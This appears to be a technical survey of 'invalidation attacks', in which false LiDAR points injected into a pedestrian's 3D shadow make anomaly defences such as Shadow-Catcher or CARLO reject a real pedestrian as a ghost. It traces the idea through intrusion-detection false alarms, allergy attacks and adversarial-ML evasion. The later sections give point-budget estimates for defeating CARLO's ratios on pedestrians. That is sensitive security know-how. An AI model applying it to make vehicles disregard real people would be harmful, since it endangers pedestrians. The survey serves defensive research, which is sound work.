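# Invalidation attacks on anomaly detectors: making real objects look fake with a limited number of injected points

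## Background: how a check for fake objects can be turned against real ones

An invalidation attack makes a security check reject something real. The clearest worked case concerns self-driving cars. Suppose a pedestrian stands eight metres in front of one. The car's laser scanner measures her correctly, and the detection software reports a pedestrian there. Then someone at the roadside sends false laser signals to the scanner, which add a few dozen measurements in the empty space behind her. The car also runs a program that looks for faked objects. One sign of a fake is measurements behind it, because a solid body would have blocked the light. The program finds the extra measurements and labels the pedestrian a ghost object, meaning one that the detector reports because of injected data when nothing is there.

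Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) introduced this attack in *Shadow-Catcher* while testing their own defence, and studied it with recorded driving data rather than on a road. The problem they had noticed applies to any defence that trusts objects because they have some physical property, since it gives an adversary a reason to spoil that property in real objects.

### From laser pulses to a list of objects

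LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance by timing light. The sensor fires a short pulse of near-infrared light and records when the reflection returns. The pulse travels to the object and back, so an object at distance d returns it after a time t with d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. For the pedestrian at eight metres, t is about 53 billionths of a second. The sensor calculates distance from this delay alone, so a false pulse arriving at a chosen moment produces a false measurement at a chosen distance.

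Each measurement becomes a point with three spatial coordinates and a number for the strength of the reflection. The points from one scan form a point cloud. Much of the early work on fake LiDAR objects used KITTI, a set of recordings from real traffic in Karlsruhe. Geiger, Lenz and Stiller describe the scanner on the KITTI car as having 64 beams, turning ten times a second and collecting about 1.3 million points per second, with a range of 120 metres and an accuracy of 2 centimetres. A single scan contains about 100,000 points, according to KITTI's *Raw data* page.

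Very few of the points in a lidar scan fall on any one person, and the number drops quickly with distance. Hau and colleagues counted 455 on the average KITTI pedestrian at 5 to 10 metres, 207 at 10 to 15 metres and 99 at 15 to 20 metres. They allowed their attacker 200 false points per scan, which is 0.2 percent of the point cloud but about as many points as fall on a real pedestrian at 12 metres.

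A LiDAR's laser cannot reach the region behind a solid object, so that region, the 3D shadow, should hold almost no points. Hau and colleagues searched 120 KITTI scans by hand and found shadows for 597 of 607 objects. In its default mode, a LiDAR keeps only the strongest return from each direction, so a false point replaces the genuine point on the same line of sight. A false point in a pedestrian's shadow therefore removes one of the points on the pedestrian.

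A point cloud contains only positions, so a driving system uses a 3D object detector, nowadays a neural network, to find the objects in it. For each object, the detector outputs a category (car, pedestrian, cyclist), a confidence score and a bounding box, which is a rectangular 3D box that encloses the object. The system keeps the boxes whose score is high enough. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three detector designs. The first flattens the point cloud into a view from above and treats it like an image, the second divides space into small cells (voxels) and summarises the points in each, and the third works on the points directly. The voxel design is the most widely adopted in driving, according to *Semantic-Supervised Spatial-Temporal Fusion for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2025).

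All these networks learn from examples which patterns of points go with which objects, but not necessarily the physics behind those patterns. A real car a few metres ahead should return about 2,000 points, yet Sun and colleagues made all three designs report a car there in roughly 80 percent of attempts by injecting 60 false points. Their explanation is that a car half hidden behind another also returns few points, and the networks had learned to accept such sparse patterns without checking whether anything was in the way.

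An anomaly-based defence flags inputs whose measured features differ from those of normal, genuine inputs. In the LiDAR systems discussed here, it runs after the detector. It takes the detector's boxes and the original point cloud, tests each box against some physical expectation, and sends the results to the software that plans the car's movements. Engineers like this arrangement because it works with any detector and needs no retraining. However, the defence tests only the detector's boxes, so it can cast doubt on objects the detector found but cannot restore objects the detector missed.

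### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

To test a box, the defence computes features of the object, which are quantities such as the number of points in its shadow. Each feature is one axis of the feature space, so a classifier that uses two features places each object in a plane. A decision region is the part of this space where the classifier gives a particular answer. With a single feature, the regions are the two sides of a threshold.

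Take an invented check that counts the points in each object's shadow and flags the object as fake if the count reaches a threshold. Its designers try it on 100 ghosts and 1,000 genuine pedestrians:

| Threshold (points in the shadow) | Ghosts flagged, of 100 | Genuine pedestrians flagged, of 1,000 | False points needed to get a pedestrian flagged if her shadow already holds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
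| 5 | 95 | 120 | 3 |
| 10 | 90 | 50 | 8 |
| 20 | 70 | 10 | 18 |

The true positive rate is the share of ghosts that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine objects that it wrongly flags. At a threshold of 10, these rates are 0.90 and 0.05. "Positive" here means "flagged as fake", but papers on detectors often call the ghost itself a false positive, since the detector reported something that was not there. A stricter check catches more ghosts but also wrongly flags more pedestrians. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Each row of the table is a point on one such curve. A perfect check would reach the corner of the plot where it flags every ghost without flagging any pedestrians.

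The last column is the one that matters for invalidation, and an ROC analysis does not include it. The usual false positive rate describes genuine objects that nobody has tampered with. It measures how often a pedestrian fails the check by chance, not how many points an attacker needs to make her fail. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 10 to 20 makes the attack harder, but the detector then accepts 20 more ghosts out of 100.

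Shadow-Catcher, the defence that Hau and colleagues built on 3D shadows, computes a weighted anomaly score instead of a simple count. At the threshold they chose, it had a true positive rate of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.069. Their 120 hand-labelled scans held about five objects each, so at that rate roughly one scan in three would contain a wrongly flagged object before any further processing. They report that the false positives were real objects whose shadows contained points from a larger object behind them. This can happen when a van is parked behind a cyclist, for example, and an invalidation attack causes it deliberately by injecting points into the shadow. Hau and colleagues anticipated such attacks and added a second classifier to distinguish the shadows of ghosts from those of real objects under attack, so their adversary has to get past both stages.

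### Four goals that are easy to confuse

An adversary who can tamper with a point cloud may have quite different goals. The table lists what each goal requires for the attack to succeed.

| Goal | On the road | Detector's output | Verdict of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a ghost | nothing | a box | none, if the car has no such defence |
| Slip a ghost past the defence | nothing | a box | genuine |
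| Hide a real object | a pedestrian | no box | none, since there is no box to test |
| Invalidate a real object | a pedestrian | a box | fake |

Creating a ghost is the oldest and most familiar of these aims. Sun and colleagues tried to place a false car 5 to 8 metres ahead of the victim, close enough to cause a hard brake. If the victim's car has an anomaly-based defence, the adversary must also give the ghost whatever property the defence tests, such as a convincingly empty shadow. This takes separate effort, and an attack that fools the object detector every time may still fail at it.

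A removal attack aims to hide a real object by displacing or deleting its points so that the detector misses it. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how this can lead to an accident. The LiDAR detector misses the object, and the combined perception system misses it too if it relies mainly on LiDAR. The planner then makes an error, and the car collides with something.

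Only the last row of the table is invalidation. The object detector correctly outputs a box for the real object, but the check added for safety then wrongly flags the object as fake. If the car discards flagged objects, the result on the road may be the same as after a removal attack, which is why people confuse the two. But invalidation targets the check, so an object detector that withstands removal attacks very well offers no protection against it.

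Current evaluations mostly omit this case. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of attacks on LiDAR detectors, simulates the injection of phantom cars and the removal of real ones. An injection succeeds if the detector reports a box that sufficiently overlaps the phantom, and a removal succeeds if no reported box sufficiently overlaps the target. The detector still reports a box for an invalidated pedestrian, so the benchmark would not count the attack as a success. The simulation would also have trouble representing the attack, because it discards any false point that lies behind every real return on the same line of sight, and a shadow is made up of such places. Good results on *ATLAS* are therefore no evidence about invalidation, though this is not a fault in a benchmark of detectors.

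### Evasion in the other direction

Machine-learning researchers use "evasion" for attacks that alter a trained classifier's input to cause an error, but their definitions differ on whether this includes invalidation. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, a 2017 case study on Android malware detection, defines evasion as manipulating malicious samples until a classifier takes them for benign. This excludes invalidation attacks, which do the reverse. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines evasion more broadly, as changing a sample's classification to any class the attacker chooses when the model is deployed after training, and that class could be "suspicious". Hau and colleagues also describe their attack as test-time evasion, and this usage seems better because the mathematics is the same in both directions.

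The standard formulation dates from 2013 and appears in Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. A classifier computes a score g(x) from an object's features x and flags the object when g(x) is zero or more. The adversary starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the adversary has changed and d_max is the most that the adversary can change. For invalidation, x⁰ is a genuine object and the adversary tries to raise g(x) to zero or above. In the invented check with a threshold of 10, g(x) is the number of points in the shadow minus 10. The pedestrian starts with 2 points, so g(x⁰) = −8. The distance d is the number of added points, and its limit is the point budget B, the largest number of points that the adversary can inject in one scan. The attack is possible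 if B is at least 8. In practice an adversary would want a few more, since, as Biggio and colleagues point out, a sample that only just crosses the boundary fails after a slight adjustment of the threshold.

The adversary has less freedom when the detector uses several features. Biggio and colleagues mention PDF files, where an attacker can add content but not easily remove it, and one addition may change several features together. False LiDAR points have a similar effect, since twenty new points in a shadow change both the number of point clusters and their density. The reachable set is the set of all feature combinations that an adversary can give a particular object within the budget. An invalidation attack can succeed only if this set overlaps the region that the detector classifies as fake.

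The two directions differ in the harm they cause. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, separates integrity violations, in which something malicious gets through while the system otherwise works normally, from availability violations, which deny legitimate users the system's normal functions. Its overview puts evasion under integrity and lists no availability attacks on test data. In the corresponding category, NIST lists attacks that slow a model down or waste its energy. Invalidation uses the method of evasion, but its effect is closer to a loss of availability, because the car no longer recognizes a legitimate party, the pedestrian, as real.

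The strength of an invalidation attack depends on four things. An adversary who knows the features and decision regions can calculate the smallest change that will succeed instead of guessing. The budget B limits how far the object's features can move in one scan. Control over placement determines whether the false points land where the defence gives them weight. In their robustness test, Hau and colleagues assumed that the adversary could put every point where it was needed. Finally, the system's response to a flag determines whether the car drops the pedestrian from its plans or keeps the pedestrian in them with a warning.

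## False alarms and limited budgets in earlier attacks on detectors, 2000–2020

An invalidation attack combines two older ideas, deliberately triggering false alarms and finding the smallest change that moves an input across a decision boundary. People were already triggering false alarms in network security software by 2001, and researchers studying spam filters described the smallest-change problem in 2004. The two ideas developed mostly separately. Researchers who studied false alarms seldom asked how little an attacker needed to do to cause one, and those who studied the smallest-change problem nearly always focused on getting bad inputs accepted.

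### Flooding a detector with false alarms

A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Many of these systems, including Snort, rely on signatures, which describe known attacks by features such as a port number, a packet header setting or a string of text. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, showed that anyone who knows the signatures can set off Snort's alarms at will. Their test program sent decoy packets that matched nearly every rule in Snort's files, several hundred in all. They called the attack squealing.

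Squealing worked because Snort judged each packet by itself. A packet that makes sense only in the middle of an exchange between two computers triggered the alarm even if no exchange had begun. Patton and colleagues suggested that an attacker could hide a real intrusion among false alarms, or forge the sender's address so that an innocent machine seemed to be attacking. An attacker could also repeat one false alarm until the administrator learned to ignore it, then carry out the attack that the alarm was meant to detect. They argued for these uses, but their experiment established only that the alarms went off.

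A tool called Stick exploited the same weakness with a flood of false alarms. In *Fun with Packets*, its author, Giovanni, wrote that it targeted "the human processes that support intrusion detection", not the network. Organisations hire enough analysts for a normal load of alarms, so a large number of false ones makes the real one impossible to find. Stick produced more than 450 alarms in two seconds and drove the sensor's processor to full load. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Stick DOS*, the same author, under the name Cortez (2001), reported that Snort began to drop packets and that RealSecure, a commercial product, failed two seconds into the attack. The flood could therefore disable the detector as well as overwhelm the analysts. The US National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC) warned that an intruder might do this and then attack the network behind the detector.

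Internet Security Systems, the company behind RealSecure, issued two fixes. According to Information Security News, it also pointed out that the attacker's bandwidth limits what Stick can do. This limit was about as close as this early work came to a budget, but it described how much noise an attacker could make, not how much was needed to get one particular thing flagged.

The better remedy was to require more evidence before raising an alarm. Patton and colleagues proposed that detectors check whether a suspicious packet belongs to a real connection, and Giovanni found two products that already did so. In 2001, a false alarm mostly wasted an analyst's time because, as Giovanni also noted, defenders rarely automated their responses for fear of cutting off their own service.

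### Making a defence block legitimate traffic

Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, soon spread too fast for people to write signatures against them, so researchers built systems that generate signatures automatically. These systems collect suspicious traffic, extract recurring patterns, and block all later traffic that contains them. False alarms now blocked legitimate users' traffic.

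Chung and Mok (2006) named the allergy attack in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*. The adversary leads the system to generate a signature that matches normal traffic, and the network's own filter then blocks that traffic. They tested the attack on Autograph, which identifies machines scanning the network and then looks for repeated strings in what those machines send. Their two attacking machines behaved like scanners and then sent pieces of an ordinary web page request, which Autograph misidentified as parts of a worm.

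The experiment targeted three pages on a university website. Chung and Mok made the task harder by giving Autograph a list of strings it could not use as signatures, taken from the target requests and from requests for five related pages. They ran ten rounds for each setting. Each round used 30 pieces, with 50 connections per piece from each machine, for a total of about 3,000 connections. Whenever the pieces were at least as long as Autograph's minimum string length, at least eight of the ten rounds produced a signature that would block the page. Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, so the attack was often less precise than they wanted.

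Chung and Mok fed Autograph recorded traffic from their own two machines, without the background noise of a live network, and no real website went down. They expected twenty machines and more repetition to overcome the noise, but they did not test this or search for the smallest number of connections that would work.

Chung and Mok's explanation of the weakness also applies to physical detectors. Autograph had a low false positive rate, but its safeguards were designed for false positives that arise naturally, not for deliberate ones. It also turned strings into signatures because they recurred in suspicious traffic, whether or not they helped a worm to spread. Vigilante, the one system they judged not to be vulnerable, replays a detected attack in an isolated environment and derives its filter from the conditions that made the attack work. An adversary cannot easily make a harmless request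 meet those conditions.

Another of Chung and Mok's examples, worked out on paper, is close to an invalidation attack. It targets FLIPS, a system whose anomaly detector compares how often each byte value occurs in a request with how often it occurs in normal traffic. Chung and Mok added 100 bytes of a rare value to an ordinary 475-byte request, enough to make it look abnormal. A second packet, containing a real attack, would then cause FLIPS to store the padded request as a signature. FLIPS measured the similarity of two requests as 2C/(S₁ + S₂), where C is the length of their longest common string and S₁ and S₂ are their lengths. The similarity of the ordinary and padded requests is 2 × 475/(475 + 575), or about 0.90, well above the threshold for blocking. As in an invalidation attack, the adversary makes a normal input look abnormal by adding a limited amount of material, but here the material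 is added to a separate copy. The filter then rejects the legitimate user's unaltered request because it resembles that copy.

The first clear case of a false-alarm attack with a limited budget was against a spam filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes an attack on SpamBayes, which learns from labelled messages which words indicate spam. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, and once the filter has trained on them as spam, those words count against legitimate mail too. An attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the filter useless. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports this number as 101 messages for an initial training set of 10,000. A more focused version used words that the attacker expected in one particular email, so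 that the filter would keep that email from its recipient.

### Where invalidation fits among attacks on learning systems

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks on learning systems by when the adversary intervenes, what kind of error the adversary wants, and how many inputs the error should affect. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) refined this three-axis taxonomy.

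The first axis separates training-time attacks, which change what the classifier learns, from test-time attacks, which leave the classifier alone and exploit its existing mistakes. (Their own words are "causative" and "exploratory".) The second is the division between integrity and availability from the previous section, and here an availability attack usually makes the system reject harmless inputs. Along the third axis, an attack may be targeted at one particular input or indiscriminate. The first two axes give four combinations:

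| | Integrity: a harmful input passes | Availability: a harmless input fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Training-time** | A spammer sends innocent messages containing the words of a coming campaign, so that the filter learns to accept them | Allergy attacks; the attacks on SpamBayes |
| **Test-time** | A spammer rewrites a message until the existing filter accepts it | Invalidation attacks |

Invalidation belongs in the last cell because it leaves the trained classifier unchanged and makes it reject a genuine object. It is also targeted, since the adversary chooses which pedestrian to discredit. This placement would have been awkward under the 2006 definition of availability, which required enough errors to make the system "effectively unusable". By 2010 the emphasis had moved to benign inputs that the system wrongly filters out, and a targeted attack needs only one such error.

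That cell was nearly empty in 2010. Barreno and colleagues could list only ordinary denial-of-service attacks on systems that do not learn, and remarked that attacks of this kind on learning components "are not common". They suspected that an adversary who wants to deny service but cannot influence the training has better options. Even their invented example involves no classification error. A spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge mailing, and the victim's real messages are lost among thousands of automatic replies.

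Their second hypothetical case is closer to an invalidation attack. In it, a network automatically blocks any machine that launches an attack, so an adversary could get a legitimate machine blocked by sending attacks that seem to come from it. Here too the adversary fabricates separate evidence against the victim and alters nothing that the victim sends. An invalidation attack directly alters the data about the victim, so the amount of alteration matters a great deal.

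### The cheapest change that crosses the boundary

The second idea, a limited budget, came from spam. Spammers could get a message past a filter by adding innocent words or disguising suspicious ones, but every change made the message slightly less effective at selling. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with costs and gains.

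Their classifier was naive Bayes, which gives each feature of a message a score for how strongly it suggests spam and adds up the scores. The logarithm of a probability ratio provides the score:

LO(xᵢ) = log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)].

If the total exceeds a threshold, the message counts as spam, and gap(x) is the amount by which it exceeds it. The adversary wants to change some features from xᵢ to x′ᵢ, at a cost Wᵢ for each change, so as to

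minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ), subject to Σ [LO(xᵢ) − LO(x′ᵢ)] ≥ gap(x).

In an invented example, a message scores 3 above the threshold. Replacing one word would lower the score by 2 and carry a penalty of 1 for the attacker. Replacing another would also lower it by 2, with a penalty of 2, and removing a link would lower it by 3.5, with a penalty of 4. The attacker should replace both words, because that lowers the score enough for a total penalty of 3. With hundreds of features, finding the best combination is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Dalvi and colleagues gave a practical method that rounds the scores to whole numbers and builds up the answer one feature at a time.

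The adversary in this model makes the change only if its cost is lower than the gain from deceiving the classifier, so a spammer who would earn less than 3 from the invented message does not alter it. This adversary has no fixed budget and is limited by profit, whereas a LiDAR attacker's point budget is a limit on capability that holds however much the attacker could gain.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the adversary knew everything about the classifier. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and replaced it with an adversary who can submit inputs and see the verdicts. They measured the cost of an input x by its distance from the input the adversary would ideally use, xᵃ:

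a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The "minimal adversarial cost" is the smallest a(x) among all the inputs that the classifier accepts as harmless. To describe invalidation, one starts from a genuine input and takes the smallest a(x) among all the inputs that the classifier rejects.

If the classifier is a weighted sum of continuous features, the adversary's best strategy is to change only one feature. Closing the gap to the decision threshold with feature i alone takes a change of gap/|wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the feature's weight, and has a total cost of aᵢ × gap/|wᵢ|, where aᵢ is the cost per unit of change. The adversary therefore picks the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose the gap is 8. A feature with weight 4 and a cost of 2 per unit must change by two units, for a total cost of 4. A feature with weight 1 and a cost of 0.25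 per unit must change by eight units, but the total cost is only 2. The most heavily weighted feature is therefore not always the most vulnerable, so a designer has to know the cost of changing each feature.

Lowd and Meek proved that an adversary can get as close as desired to the smallest change needed, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For features that are either present or absent, and whose changes all count equally, they guaranteed a result at most twice the minimum. They also proved that it can be extremely hard to determine whether a given feature of such a classifier ever matters. An adversary can therefore find a good attack without fully understanding the classifier.

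Barreno and colleagues observed in 2006 that when many installations use the same classifier, an adversary with access to one copy can test an attack on it before using it elsewhere. This weakens the case for keeping a defence secret. The same would apply to a check that a manufacturer installs in every car of one model.

### PDF files and an attacker who can only add

A real adversary often cannot change features in both directions. Biggio and colleagues applied their budget-limited formulation to this case, using malicious PDF files. Their features were counts of how often particular keywords occurred in a file. Removing objects with these keywords may break the file or the malicious code inside it. With x⁰ for the original file, the problem becomes

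minimise g(x), subject to Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) ≤ d_max and xᵢ ≥ xᵢ⁰ for every feature i.

The first condition limits the number of additions, and the second allows no other changes. Biggio and colleagues solved the problem by gradient descent. They calculated which additions would lower the score fastest, made them, and repeated this until the budget ran out.

The experiments used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, split at random into equal training and test sets five times, with about 100 keywords in each run. Every classifier was set to a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, and the experiments measured how many malicious files evaded detection as the budget rose from 0 to 50 additions. A linear support vector machine, which classifies by a weighted sum, missed almost all of them after five to ten additions. As Lowd and Meek's analysis would suggest, the attack on it kept adding the most useful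 keyword until that feature reached its maximum value, then moved on to the next.

Adversaries without access to the classifier also had a high chance of success. They trained a substitute on a small data set of their own and altered files to deceive it, and those files usually deceived the real classifier too. Neural networks appeared much harder to evade, but Biggio and colleagues attributed this partly to flat areas in the networks' scores. Gradient descent gets stuck in these areas, so such a test may overstate the strength of a defence.

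A graph of these results is a security evaluation curve, which plots a classifier's error against the strength of the attack. At a budget of zero, the curve shows the ordinary error rate on unmodified inputs. The rise from there matters because two classifiers with the same ordinary error rate may fail at different budgets, one after five additions and the other only after fifty.

For invalidation, the curve would show the share of genuine objects that the defence flags as the point budget B grows, and it would start at the false positive rate. The invented shadow check from the previous section can illustrate this. It flags any object with 10 or more points in its shadow, which 50 of the 1,000 untouched pedestrians have. If the adversary can put 5 more points in any shadow, every pedestrian who already had 5 gets flagged, and there are 120 of these. With 10 more points, all 1,000 pedestrians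 fail:

| Points added to the shadow | Pedestrians flagged at threshold 10 | Pedestrians flagged at threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding k points to every shadow has the same effect as lowering the threshold by k. In this simple case, the whole curve can be calculated from the distribution of untouched objects. The calculation is harder when one added point changes several features.

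### Testing against attackers who know the defence

The value of a security evaluation curve depends on the attack used to produce it. Barreno and colleagues describe an early example from 2002, in which researchers rewrote known attacks to achieve the same ends through different sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The rewritten attacks got past an anomaly detector that looked for unusual sequences. The detector's good performance against the original attacks did not predict its performance against an attacker who knew how it worked.

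Adversarial examples are inputs, usually images, changed so slightly that a person hardly notices but a classifier gets the answer wrong. Many researchers proposed detectors to flag them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten of these detectors on small images of digits and everyday objects. They designed attacks to deceive the classifier and the detector together, and they got past all ten detectors.

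In one of their techniques, Carlini and Wagner treated a classifier and its detector as a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". Their attack searches for an image that falls into a wrong class other than "adversarial". An invalidation attack would search for a small change that moves a correctly classified image into the "adversarial" class. The same mathematical construction covers both attacks, though Carlini and Wagner set out to test only the first.

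By 2020 most researchers proposing new defences knew to test them with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented them all. Most of these defences had already been tested with attacks described as adaptive, but those attacks were usually poorly fitted to the defence. No single standard attack would have exposed every weakness, so a tester has to work out what each defence relies on and target that.

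These failures are good reason to be suspicious of any defence that only its own designers have attacked. But in all of them, the defence accepted bad inputs. A defence can pass all of these tests and still reject genuine inputs after a tiny change to them, since a stricter detector tends to leave less room between normal inputs and its boundary.

Authors usually report the false positive rate alongside the detection rate, but they attack only the inputs used to measure the detection rate. This makes it easy to miss that the false positive rate was not tested under attack. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019) went further than most by estimating the smallest number of false training samples an adversary would need to defeat three common anomaly detectors, but it still defined defeat as an anomaly passing as normal.

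The habit goes back to the founding models, in which Dalvi and colleagues stated as a rule that the adversary cannot modify innocent inputs. This is sensible for email, because a spammer cannot alter messages that other people send. A driving system's sensors do not keep inputs separate in this way, because the adversary's false points arrive in the same scan as a pedestrian's real ones.

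## Fake LiDAR objects and the first consistency checks, 2015–2021

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers increased the number of false points they could inject into a LiDAR scan from a handful to about 200. They were all trying to create fake objects, and the first defences were designed to detect those objects. An attacker can use the same false points to make a real object look fake, and the definitions of the defences show where the points would have to go.

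### From ten false points to two hundred

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack that sent delayed copies of a LiDAR's own pulses back to it. The sensor reported walls 40, 50 and 70 metres away, although the real wall was one metre away. Its built-in tracking software labelled the fake walls as large unknown objects, and sometimes as cars. Because of delays in the equipment, no fake object could appear closer than 20 metres.

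In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) removed this limit on a different sensor, a 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16. Their false points could appear between the attacker and the victim, but they never injected more than ten per scan, in a strip 2 degrees wide. They argued that even ten points could be dangerous because the strip is 1.9 metres wide at 55 metres, about the width of a car, and a car travelling at 60 miles per hour needs about 55 metres to brake. They did not test whether any detection software would identify ten points as a car.

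Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, injected points across all 16 beams of the same sensor model, over a width of 8 degrees. They could inject around 100 points, but only about 60, near the centre of the attacking beam, appeared reliably, so they ran their analysis with 20, 40 and 60 points. Later papers cite different totals for this attack. Sun and colleagues give 60, while Hau and colleagues give 100. The fairer number is 60 if the attack has to work on demand.

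Cao and colleagues added recorded false points to road scans and ran the scans through Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They tried 100 directions around the car and then 100 random patterns of 160 points each, and Apollo never reported an obstacle. When they optimised the positions, about 30 percent of attempts succeeded, and a wider search over starting positions raised this to about 75 percent. Placement mattered more than the number of points, so rating a defence by point budget alone overlooks an important factor.

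Sun and colleagues then improved the timing and widened the beam slightly, which gave them up to 200 stable points within 10 degrees.

| Work | Most points in one scan | Width | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | not counted | not measured | nothing closer than 20 metres |
| Shin and colleagues, 2017 | 10 | 2° | a single row of points |
| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | about 100, of which 60 reliable | 8° | unstable away from the centre |
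| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | 200 | 10° | positions accurate only to about 10 cm |

Two hundred points became the standard budget because it was the largest number anyone had demonstrated, and designers of defences usually assume the strongest known attacker. *GhostBuster* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the Shadow-Catcher paper, allowed the attacker 100 points and cited Cao's group. The published version allows 200 points within 10 degrees and cites Sun's group.

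The number of injected points was measured with one set of laboratory equipment, and Cao and colleagues expected better equipment to raise it. It also comes from a 16-beam scanner, whereas the defences were tested on KITTI's 64-beam scans. It gives little indication of how precisely an attacker can place the points. Sun and colleagues produced only two finely controlled patterns with real lasers, of 140 and 47 points, and inserted the rest of their attacks into the data by computer. Measurements from 2023 onwards revised both the number of points and the precision.

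### CARLO: does the object block the light?

A real car a few metres ahead stops nearly every laser beam that reaches it, whereas most beams pass between sixty false points and return from the road behind. Sun and colleagues built a defence called CARLO on this difference. For each detected box, CARLO computes two ratios from the viewing cone, meaning all the beams that would meet the box.

The first is the laser-penetration ratio:

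g = N_behind / (N_front + N_inside + N_behind),

where the three numbers count the points in the cone that lie in front of the box, inside it and behind it. A solid car has a low g and a sparse ghost a high one.

The second is the free-space ratio. CARLO divides the box into cubes with sides of 0.25 metres and follows each beam from the sensor to the point it recorded. Any cube that a beam crosses counts as free, because it must contain only air. The ratio f is the number of free cubes divided by the total number of cubes. Beams cannot get far into a real car, so they leave most of the cubes in its box uncrossed and f is low.

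Sun and colleagues measured both ratios on KITTI cars and on 600 simulated ghosts. The free-space ratio separated the two groups completely, even when the boxes were slightly misplaced, but it took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle to compute. The penetration ratio took about 5 milliseconds, but the groups overlapped when boxes were misplaced because points from the road were counted. CARLO therefore computes the penetration ratio first. It accepts the object if this ratio is below a lower threshold, rejects it if the ratio is above an upper one, and computes the free-space ratio only for the cases in between. This reduced the average time to 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

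CARLO reduced the average success rate of the ghost attacks from around 80 percent to 5.5 percent. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was at least 99.5 percent, and the real vehicles it wrongly flagged were all at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the adversary tried to lower f by shrinking the ghost's box, but it failed. They warned that CARLO would stop working against an attacker who could inject about 1,500 points, because a ghost with that many points would look like a real car. The attacker in these tests only created ghosts and never tried to get a real car rejected.

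The same team also designed a detector that learns about blocked beams during training. It cut the attack success rate to 2.3 percent but required retraining and was slightly less accurate. Such a detector does not separately label objects as fake, so an invalidation attack in the strict sense does not apply to it, though false points might still lower its confidence in a real object.

### Which way false points push a real object

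A false point behind a real object replaces a point on it, so N_inside falls by one, N_behind rises by one, and the total N stays the same. Each such point raises g by 1/N, which brings the object closer to being classified as fake. A false point inside or in front of the box can only lower g or leave it unchanged.

A budget of B points can therefore raise g by at most B/N, so small objects are much more exposed. Adding 200 false points raises g by at most 0.1 for a nearby car with 2,000 points in its cone, but by up to 0.5 for a pedestrian with 400.

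Genuine pedestrians also start closer to CARLO's boundary between genuine and fake objects. Hau and colleagues were the first to test CARLO on pedestrians. They computed the ratio g for the genuine pedestrians in KITTI and for 200 ghost pedestrians placed 6 metres ahead, and the two groups overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. A pedestrian's cone contains few points, so a little noise changes the ratio a lot. Some of the overlap may also come from distance, since the genuine pedestrians were not all at 6 metres like the ghosts.

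Suppose that someone adjusts CARLO to pedestrians and sets the upper threshold at 0.8. An invented pedestrian has 200 points on her body and 200 behind her, so g is 0.5. After k replacements, g is (200 + k)/400, which passes 0.8 at k = 121. She still has 79 points on her body, and the detector would probably still report her. In *GhostBuster*, a detector called Point-GNN reported 98.5 percent of fake pedestrians made of only 60 points. (It reported just 19 percent of fake cars made of 60 points, so pedestrians are the easier ghosts as well.)

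The free-space ratio may be even easier to distort. A pedestrian's box that is three cubes wide, three deep and seven high has 21 cubes on the face toward the car, each with two more behind it. A false point behind the box makes CARLO treat the whole path to that point as empty, and one beam is enough to mark a cube as free, whatever the other beams hit. About 21 well-placed points could therefore mark nearly the entire box as free. This estimate follows from the definition of the ratio, and Sun and colleagues did not test it.

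In the only test of f on pedestrians, Hau and colleagues placed the points of 60 real pedestrians 6 metres in front of the car, once in full and once thinned to 60 points each. Most had an f of exactly zero in both versions, so the check could not distinguish sparse fake pedestrians from dense ones. This is puzzling because, by the original definition, some cubes should count as free when beams pass between the 60 points. The zeros may partly reflect how Hau's group programmed the check, but either way they give little reason to trust f for small objects.

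### Shadow-Catcher's first stage

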